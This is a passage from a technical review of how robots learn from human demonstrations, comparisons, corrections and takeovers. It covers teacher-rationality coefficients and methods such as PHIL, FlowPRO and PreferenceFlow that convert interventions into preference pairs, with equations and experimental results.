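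What the robot has to learn also affects what it asks for. In later experiments, Callaghan's robot tended to request a wider variety of inputs when it had to learn both how much each feature mattered and specific target values, such as a particular distance from the laptop.

INQUIRE's simulated teacher never made mistakes, and the system used the same high rationality coefficient, 20, for every kind of input. Callaghan suggests a separate coefficient for each.

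### Measuring how reliable each kind of feedback is

Ghosal and colleagues tested separate coefficients on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured squares, where the reward depends on the colours a trajectory crosses. The robot calibrated $\beta$ using five inputs for each of four known reward functions, then interpreted five inputs about an unknown one.

In a small example, overestimating $\beta$ is much worse than underestimating it. Suppose the robot is considering two reward functions that prefer opposite options in every pair, each by one point, and the teacher's true $\beta$ is 1. The teacher then answers correctly 73% of the time, and there is a 12% chance that most of five answers are wrong. If three are wrong, a robot that assumes the correct $\beta$ still gives the true reward function a probability of 27%, while one that assumes a $\beta$ of 5 gives it 0.7%. If all five answers are right,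 a robot that assumes a $\beta$ of 0.2 gives the true reward function a probability of 73%, compared with 99% under the correct $\beta$.

Ghosal and colleagues prove that overestimating is harmful in general. If the teacher makes a choice $c$ when the best one was $c^*$, then under the true reward function $r^*$

$$P(c \mid r^*, \hat\beta) \le e^{-\hat\beta\,(r^*(c^*) - r^*(c))}$$

so the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed coefficient $\hat\beta$ grows. They also state that after an error-free choice, the true reward function is a most likely one whatever $\hat\beta$ the robot assumes. This goes too far. If two paths differ only in clearance, the choice fits best with a teacher who cares about nothing but clearance, even if the real teacher also dislikes long paths. But an error-free comparison does always favour the true reward function over any that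 would have reversed the answer.

In simulation, underestimating $\beta$ barely affected the robot's behaviour, although the learned rewards were further from the true ones. Fitting $\beta$ also helped with some teachers whose errors were not random. One simulated teacher thought too little about later consequences and too much about the most intense moment. With this teacher, the robot's regret was 0.37 with a $\beta$ of 1, 0.11 with a fitted $\beta$, and 0.05 when it knew the exact biases. Fitting $\beta$ did not help with teachers who were too optimistic about how their actions would turn out.

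Which kind of feedback to ask for depends partly on the person's bias. Someone who misjudges how the robot will respond gives poor demonstrations but can still compare two finished runs. Corrections probably share this weakness with demonstrations, because a person pushing the robot's arm must also anticipate its response.

### When a comparison says more than a richer input

Ghosal and colleagues also compared kinds of feedback at the same $\beta$. Demonstrations were the most informative when the teacher was reliable, while comparisons were the most informative when the teacher was error-prone. This is surprising because a demonstrator chooses from every possible trajectory, while a labeller chooses from only two.

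Their explanation is that many of a demonstrator's options reveal little. An error-prone demonstrator often picks one of these, while the robot can leave them out of a comparison. Comparisons also have a weakness, since the robot may ask about something the teacher doesn't care about. In their example, the two effects balance at a $\beta$ of about 1.

Ghosal and colleagues did not test corrections, but the four complaints about the cup show the same reversal. Suppose the right push is worth one point more than each wrong one, and each comparison splits the complaints evenly, with one point between its two paths. In the last column, the teacher could also push in four directions that have nothing to do with any complaint:

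| $\beta$ | One comparison | One push out of four | One push out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.17 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 2.2 | 0.53 bits | 0.79 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 3 | 0.72 bits | 1.24 bits | 1.05 bits |

With four pushes, the comparison beats the correction only when $\beta$ is below about 0.8, and only slightly. With eight, it beats the correction until $\beta$ reaches about 1.9, where the teacher picks the better of two paths 87% of the time. So a correction can lose its advantage even if the teacher pushes and compares with the same $\beta$, and an arm with seven joints allows many irrelevant pushes.

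A wrong $\beta$ can therefore lead the robot to ask for the wrong kind of input and to misinterpret the input it gets. In one simulation by Ghosal and colleagues, comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations, and the correct $\beta$ values mattered most for choosing what to ask for. In another, demonstrations were the most reliable and the robot overestimated every $\beta$. It still asked mainly for demonstrations but treated them as more reliable than they were, so the correct values mattered most for interpreting the input.

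Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made demonstrations hard on purpose by having the marker move six squares a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and saw how long each trajectory had spent on each colour.

Fitting $\beta$ significantly improved learning from demonstrations but made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain from fitting $\beta$ was especially large when the robot chose between the two kinds of input. The study shows that measuring $\beta$ helps when one kind of input is much harder to give, but it does not show how much harder demonstrations are to give on a real arm. The calibration also requires people to act on a reward function that someone else has given them,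 and the robot's choices did not account for the time and effort each input takes.

### What the emergency stops imply for interventions

The closest Ghosal and colleagues came to corrections was the emergency stop, which they tested only in simulation. Their simulated teacher sees the robot's whole planned trajectory and picks the moment at which to end it. The probability of stopping at step $t$ is

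$$P(t \mid \xi, r, \beta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi_{0:t})\big)}{\sum_{k=0}^{T}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi_{0:k})\big)}$$

where $\xi_{0:t}$ is the trajectory up to that step. Jeon and colleagues gave the teacher two options, to stop or not. Here every step is an option, so a stop in a 25-step run could convey up to 4.7 bits through its timing.

When the simulated teacher stopped the robot unreliably, fitting $\beta$ improved what the robot learned, as it did for demonstrations and comparisons. A robot that learns from interventions should therefore fit $\beta$ to how reliably people time them, rather than reuse the value from their comparisons.

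When the teacher's stops were shortsighted instead of random, fitting $\beta$ brought only a slight improvement that was not significant, although it helped considerably with shortsighted comparisons. Real interventions may have a similar problem, because a low $\beta$ allows for stops that are too early as often as too late, but a slow supervisor is always late. A robot would need to model the supervisor's delay.

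Real supervisors also cannot see the whole planned trajectory in advance. Because a stop doesn't show the robot a new path, these results apply to the decision to intervene, not to the motion the teacher supplies afterwards.

### Rich input first, comparisons second

A common recipe is to start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues prove a theorem in its favour. Let $D$ be the demonstrations, $q^*$ the answers to questions the robot chooses after seeing them, and $\tilde q$ the answers to questions it chooses without them. Then

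$$I(w; D, q^*) = I(w;D) + I(w; q^* \mid D) \;\ge\; I(w;D) + I(w;\tilde q \mid D) = I(w; D, \tilde q)$$

The demonstrations convey the same information whenever they arrive, but the robot can ask better questions once it has seen them.

For example, suppose there are four possible complaints about the cup, and a demonstration narrows them to two, the laptop or the roundabout path. The robot can then ask which of the two it is, and the demonstration and answer together convey two bits. If the robot asks first, it might ask whether the complaint is in that pair or the other pair. The demonstration then adds no new information, so the total is one bit.

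The theorem has several premises:

- The content of the demonstrations does not depend on when the teacher gives them.
- The robot's model of the teacher, including $\beta$, is right.
- The number of demonstrations and questions is fixed in advance.
- The questions asked after the demonstrations are at least as informative, taken together, as those the robot would have asked without them.

The last premise holds when a robot asks a single question or plans a series of questions as a whole. It can fail when a robot picks each question as if no others will follow, as theirs does.

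Bıyık and colleagues simulated teachers who gave one demonstration and 15 comparisons in four environments. Starting with the demonstration was consistently better than starting with the comparisons, but only slightly. They used a single demonstration because the difference became very small when teachers gave more.

Having at least one demonstration mattered more. In another experiment, a robot with one demonstration and ten comparisons learned as much as one with 20 to 35 comparisons and no demonstration. But with a simulated Fetch arm, which is hard to demonstrate on, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one.

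Fifteen people trained a real Fetch robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. To make the test fair, the researchers chose these numbers so that a simulated learner would be about equally accurate with either method. Participants preferred the combined method and thought its robot did the task better. They did not find it easier, and some complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question, or more than 11 minutes in all.

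Ghosal and colleagues object to a general rule of collecting demonstrations first, because an error-prone teacher may convey more through comparisons. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the order of the two kinds of input when the number of each is fixed. The theorem therefore doesn't help a robot with time for just one more input decide which kind to request. When Larian and colleagues gave robots five queries of one kind, demonstrations worked better, but their teachers never made mistakes.

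The theorem applies only partly to corrections. If a robot has a log of old corrections, their content is fixed, and it should learn from them before choosing its questions. But a live correction responds to what the robot is doing. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup much too high and slightly too near a laptop. The teacher pushes the cup down first. If comparisons have already taught the robot to carry the cup low, the same teacher pushes it away from the laptop instead. The information in a live correction therefore depends on when it comes, so the theorem's first premise fails, and it may be better to start with comparisons.

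Mehta and Losey cite the theorem to support their default order of demonstrations, then corrections, then comparisons, but they did not test other orders. The finding that INQUIRE requests corrections first comes from one abstract problem with a perfect teacher. Bıyık and colleagues say that once a robot can request several kinds of input, the best order may depend on how informative and how burdensome each one is. INQUIRE weighs these two factors before every query, but to do so for a real person, the robot would need a $\beta$ measured on that person's pushes.

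## Turning interventions into comparisons

A robot can also collect comparisons without asking any questions. When a teacher takes over, the robot has a record of what it was about to do and what the teacher did instead. The takeover suggests that the teacher prefers the teacher's action. Several recent methods turn each takeover into a batch of these pairs and train the robot on them, which avoids a separate labelling session.

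### One takeover, many pairs

Most of these methods train the policy directly and never learn a reward function. Each pair consists of a state $s$, the action the teacher preferred, $a^+$, and the action the teacher rejected, $a^-$. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to lower the *contrastive loss*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \pi(a^+ \mid s) - \log \pi(a^- \mid s)\big]\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

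This is the Bradley-Terry model with the logarithm of an action's probability in place of its reward. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is 1.61 when the policy is four times as likely to take the rejected action as the preferred one, and 0.22 when it is four times as likely to take the preferred one. Here, designers choose $\beta$ to suit the training, so it is no longer an estimate of how reliable the teacher is.

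*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a system called PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop). Its policy plans 30 actions at a time, enough for 1.5 seconds, and makes a new plan every half second. The teacher wears a headset that shows each plan as a coloured path in the room. In one task, the robot has to put a carrot in a pot. If the path heads for the pot before the gripper has the carrot, the teacher squeezes a trigger and steers the arm to the carrot. The policy keeps making plans during the takeover, but the robot doesn't carry them out.

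Suppose the takeover lasts three seconds and starts just as the policy makes a plan. The policy makes six plans before the teacher lets go. PHIL treats the last one as accepted, because the teacher saw it and released the trigger. It treats the other five as rejected and pairs each with a preferred motion, the 30 actions the arm performed from the same moment, so one takeover gives five pairs. In the fifth pair, the preferred motion includes half a second after the release, when the policy was back in control.

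These five comparisons are not independent, because the motions overlap and the teacher made only two decisions, when to take over and when to let go. Five comparisons of different clips would usually give the robot more information.

### Why the loss needs an anchor

The contrastive loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the preferred action falls from 10% to 2% and the rejected one from 40% to 0.5%, the loss improves as much as in the example above, but the policy now almost always does something the teacher never saw.

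Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, found that this happens in practice. They trained a two-armed robot to package cosmetics and tested it with objects in familiar positions and in positions absent from its original training:

| Training | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss alone | 13% | 5% |
| Contrastive loss and copying | 87% | 70% |
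| Copying alone | 90% | 75% |
| Contrastive loss and penalty | 88% | 81% |
| All three | 94% | 91% |

The penalty applies whenever this round of training makes the policy much more or much less likely to take either action. Adding the contrastive loss to copying made the robot slightly worse without the penalty. With the penalty, the loss helped most in new positions, where the robot had more chances to make mistakes that copying had not covered.

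Every method below has some anchor of this kind. They differ mainly in what else they assume about the teacher.

### Applying a correction to states the robot has not reached

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) adds the assumption that a correction stays right for a short while. The system predicts where a car will go over the next second if it keeps steering as it is, and displays the path. If the path leads into an obstacle, the teacher takes over. The system then pairs the teacher's action with the car's action at the current state and at each of the next $L$ predicted states. The car can thus learn to turn away from positions close to the obstacle without having reached them.

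The choice of $L$ involves a trade-off. If $L$ is small, the pairs cover few of the dangerous states that the car will meet when it drives alone. If $L$ is large, some pairs are wrong, because a gentle turn that is right now may be too little half a second later. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that contains both effects:

$$J(\pi_{\text{teacher}}) - J(\pi_{\text{robot}}) = O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\big)$$

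$J$ is a policy's expected total reward, and $\epsilon$ is the error left after training. $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the states in the pairs differ from those the robot visits, and $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how much the reused correction differs from what the teacher would do in the predicted state. As $L$ grows, $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ shrinks and $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ grows. In driving, four steps (0.4 seconds) worked best.

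Five students taught a simulated car this way. After 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them under human control, the car completed 76% of test drives. The best rival method reached 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human control. With $L = 4$, each step of human control adds five pairs, so the students' driving produced about 14,500. A labeller who took ten seconds per pair would need about 40 hours to label that many, although most of the students' pairs are near copies of one another.

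Programs stood in for the teacher in three further tests:

| Task | Success of the program itself | Predictive Preference Learning | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 83% | 80%, from 1,200 expert steps | 56%, from 2,500 |
| Wiping a table | 84% | 80%, from 200 | 58%, from 2,300 |
| Placing a ring on a peg | 60% | 51%, from 48,000 | 35%, from 49,000 |

In the driving test, the program used the same rule for taking over for every method it taught, so the gap between the methods comes from how they learn.

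In a further driving test, a car that only copied the takeovers succeeded 42% of the time. One that also reused the teacher's corrections as actions to copy in the predicted states did slightly worse, at 36%. Success rose to 81% when the car copied the real takeovers and treated the reused corrections as the preferred half of a pair. A reused correction is often the wrong action in a predicted state, but it is still better than what the car would have done.

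Cai and colleagues assume that the teacher always knows the best action and performs it accurately, and they tested the method only in simulation.

### Labelling the steps before a takeover

*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) objects that methods like this one learn only from the period after a takeover, which leaves a car with a thin safety margin. Action Preference Optimization, a method by Xia and colleagues, also uses the steps before a takeover. It marks the robot's last ten actions before each takeover as undesirable, and its other actions and the teacher's as desirable.

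The labels apply to single actions because, as Xia and colleagues point out, a robot cannot easily go back and try the other option. Once it has knocked a block over, nobody can observe what the teacher would have done a second earlier. The method therefore compares each action $a$ with the policy's own past behaviour:

$$r(s,a) = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(a \mid s)}$$

Training raises $r$ for desirable actions and lowers it for undesirable ones, relative to how far the policy has drifted overall. Training gives more weight to desirable actions that the policy still predicts poorly and to undesirable actions that the policy still comes close to taking.

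This assumes that the mistake lies in the last ten steps and that whatever the teacher let pass was good. As with Expert Intervention Learning, the assumption fails when the teacher is slow to intervene.

Xia and colleagues' method raised the average success rate across four simulated tasks from 40.5% to 48%, while copying the corrections lowered it to 39%. The standard contrastive method did worst, at 37%, but it was at a disadvantage because its rejected actions were the policy's own predictions with random noise added. Xia and colleagues think the robot needs to learn from real mistakes. On a real robot that fitted a square onto a stick, their method succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 13 for copying. It also outperformed copying after the researchers moved the stick, recoloured it or changed the tablecloth, but succeeded only 30–55% of the time.

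Wu and colleagues get round the problem of going back by having the operator rewind the robot to a moment just before the mistake. A headset shows what the scene looked like then, and the operator puts the objects back and demonstrates the right motion. This yields a failure and a correction that both really happened from the same starting point. The operator decides how far back the mistake began. After three rounds on four tasks, with two different base models, the robot succeeded 92–99% of the time, compared with 80–88% for DAgger. Resetting the scene takes time, and some mistakes, such as spilt coffee, are hard to undo.

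PHIL doesn't need the robot to carry out the rejected half of a pair, because the policy can output the action it would have taken from any state without executing it. The drawback is that nobody finds out whether that action would have failed.

### Earlier takeovers or a better loss?

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on a real robot arm that picked up a banana, folded a towel, cooked a carrot and put a lemon in a drawer. Each policy learned from its original demonstrations and five runs with corrections. With one type of policy, PHIL's average success rate was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a vision-language-action model, which did every task except the banana one, PHIL averaged 76.9% and HG-DAgger 57.8%.

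But the two methods differed in two ways. PHIL's teachers saw the robot's plans and could step in before a mistake, while HG-DAgger's watched the robot without a headset and usually stepped in later. PHIL also used the contrastive loss, while HG-DAgger copied the corrections. A further experiment with the first type of policy separated the two:

| Training | Takeovers | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
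|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| Copying | Late | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Copying | Early | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Contrastive loss | Late | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Contrastive loss | Early | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| Copying | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Contrastive loss | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

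Early takeovers raised the average by three points when the robot copied them. The contrastive loss raised it by 14 points with early takeovers but lowered it by six with late ones. Each average comes from 100 runs, so chance could easily produce a gap of ten points, but the pattern suggests that the loss and early takeovers help only when used together.

One likely reason is that the teachers who stepped in late wore no headset. They never saw the plans they had supposedly rejected, so the labels on those pairs were guesses.

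This doesn't explain the last two rows, where the robot learned from two runs with early takeovers and three with late ones. Copying did almost as well as PHIL's best result, while training with the contrastive loss made the robot perform worse than it had without any corrections. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the benefit of mixing depends on the training method. A designer who already has a log of ordinary takeovers should probably not add a few previewed ones and switch to the contrastive loss.

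Early takeovers had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. Jiang and colleagues counted the recovery motions that robots made when they had nothing to recover from. In 120 successful runs, robots that had copied late takeovers made 214 of these motions, while robots that had copied early ones made 21. Someone who takes over after a slip has to show the robot how to back out of it, and the robot then repeats that motion when nothing has gone wrong.

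### Steering a policy that stays fixed

*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi et al., 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its output while it runs. It pairs ten consecutive actions by the teacher with the ten the policy would have chosen from the same state, starting a new pair at every step. A three-second takeover at 30 actions per second therefore gives 81 pairs. A separate network learns from these pairs to score actions.

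The policy is a *flow-matching* model, which starts from random numbers and refines them in small steps into a sequence of actions. PreferenceFlow adds a nudge to each step:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\,\big(v(s, a_t, t) + \lambda\, \nabla F(s, \hat a)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the change the policy would make by itself, $\hat a$ is an estimate of the finished actions, and $\nabla F$ is the direction in which the learned score $F$ rises fastest. $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score influences the actions, and setting it to zero restores the original policy. A robot could keep a separate score for each teacher, though Tang and colleagues did not try this.

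They tested the method on plugging in four kinds of connector, with 50 runs of corrections per task and only two to five seconds of steering in each run:

| Method | Average success over 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 69% |
| Policy retrained to copy the corrections | 84.5% |
| PreferenceFlow, 10 runs of corrections | 78.5% |
| PreferenceFlow, 50 runs of corrections | 90.5% |
| PreferenceFlow, labels reversed at random | 63.5% |
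| Best of five plans, chosen by the score | 92% |

The last row shows that the score is useful even without the nudge. The row above it shows that wrong labels were worse for the robot than no labels at all.

This method also needs an anchor. Tang and colleagues penalise steep slopes in the score, and they penalise any slope near actions from the original demonstrations, where the policy needs no help. When they trained the score on the pairs alone, the robot was too unstable to run. After they weakened the nudge enough to make the robot stable, it succeeded 69% of the time, the same rate as the original policy.

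The human action is the preferred one in every pair, so a network could fit all the pairs by learning to recognise human steering, without learning what makes an action good. Tang and colleagues designed their network to score each action separately so that it would be less able to pick up on style. When they let it use the relationships between actions over time, the success rate fell to 77%. They suspect the network had started to reward motions for looking human, but they have not confirmed this.

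### One label or thirty

These experiments measure whether the robot completes the task. Wang and Fitzgerald instead test how well corrections converted into comparisons reveal what the person wanted. Their study is the most direct measure of the information lost by reducing a correction to a single label.

They used 876 corrections from the shape-placing study and built pairs from each in four ways:

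- One pair says that the whole correction is better than the rest of the robot's planned path.
- Thirty pairs say the same about 30 matching moments along the two paths.
- Pairs from before the intervention say that each moment was worse than the one before, as if the teacher's patience were running out.
- Other pairs from before the intervention say that the motion first got better and then got worse.

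For each kind, they trained a *value function*, which scores individual moments of the motion. They used it to infer where the person wanted the shape to go and to predict how soon the person would step in. The goal error is the divergence between the robot's estimate and a target centred on the true goal, so lower is better. A robot that considered every position on the table equally likely would score about 2.8.

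| Pairs | Goal error, neural network | Goal error, weighted sum of features | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per correction | 0.70 | 1.70 | 1.12 s |
| Thirty matching moments | 0.07 | 1.57 | 1.18 s |
| Getting steadily worse | 0.16 | 2.10 | 0.94 s |
| Better, then worse | 0.24 | 2.57 | 1.11 s |

With a neural network, the single label left the robot about one bit short of the target, and the 30 pairs left it about a tenth of a bit short. The person's correction was the same in both cases, so the single label lost information that the correction contained. This is probably because the label compares averages over the whole motion, which dilutes the effect of the last few moments, when the gripper was closest to the goal.

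The finer pairs made little difference when the value function was a weighted sum of features, the form most theory of comparisons assumes. Splitting a label into smaller ones therefore helps only if the robot's model of the teacher is expressive enough to capture the detail.

*FlowPRO* reports a similar result for robots that learn a policy. Pairs at individual states led to success rates 3–7 points higher than pairs of whole trajectories. Part of that gap may come from the anchor, because Wu and colleagues say the whole-trajectory method has the same weakness as the plain contrastive loss.

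The pairs from before the intervention contain none of the person's motion, yet they identified the goal far better than the single label did. They also best predicted when people would step in. Comparing each moment only with the next worked better than comparing it with every later one. A teacher who stops the robot shows that things were going wrong towards the end, but not that each moment was worse than all the earlier ones.

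Wang and Fitzgerald also trained one value function on the 30 matching moments and another on the steady decline. Combined, the two did about as well as the better one on each test, and nearly as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. A version of MILE adapted to the same data was significantly less accurate on both tests, and it inferred goals less accurately for new people.

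The study has several limits. The two tests are stand-ins for what people value, the only task was picking up a shape and placing it, and nobody has trained a robot on the resulting value functions. The researchers adjusted the value function until the pairs fitted best at the right goal, using hundreds of corrections whose goals were known. The goal errors, including the 0.07 for a correction, depend on that training, and a robot without it would do worse. The figure for the single label is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 1.06.

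### Better than the plan, but still not wanted

Converting takeovers into comparisons avoids the shortage of errors in randomly chosen clips, because every pair comes from a moment when a person thought something was wrong.

In exchange, the robot no longer learns from all the other things the teacher could have done. Thirty pairs recover detail about where the motion went, but they still compare it only with the robot's own plan.

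A correct comparison can also mislead the robot. Yanking a cup away from a keyboard is better than a spill, but the teacher would not want to see it again. A robot that learns a reward function could infer from this pair that distance from the keyboard matters, then find a gentle path that scores higher than both motions. The contrastive loss compares only the two motions, and it keeps falling as the yank becomes more likely relative to the spill, although the teacher indicated only that the yank was better. The anchor has to limit this, so the choice of anchor matters. Cai and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also copy the corrections, which teaches the robot to yank. PHIL copies only the original demonstrations, which is safer if those show the cup moving calmly.

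Some researchers have started to relax the assumption that corrections are good. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026) uses a correction to define a set of acceptable motions, and trains the robot to stay within that set instead of copying the teacher's exact motion. *ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers of hard-to-steer humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad. That caution seems justified for simpler robots too, since people's corrections in *Q-OIL* were often no better than the robot's own actions.

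Nearly all the evidence for conversion comes from tasks with undisputed goals, such as plugging in a cable or staying on the road. Cai and colleagues told their drivers to put safety first and then to teach the car their own style, but the results they report for those drivers measure success and progress along the route. An ordinary comparison can supply the missing information about style. After a takeover, the robot could show the teacher the yank beside a slow path around the keyboard and ask which is better. Answering takes ten seconds, and the pairs from that takeover can't provide the answer because none of them includes the slow path.
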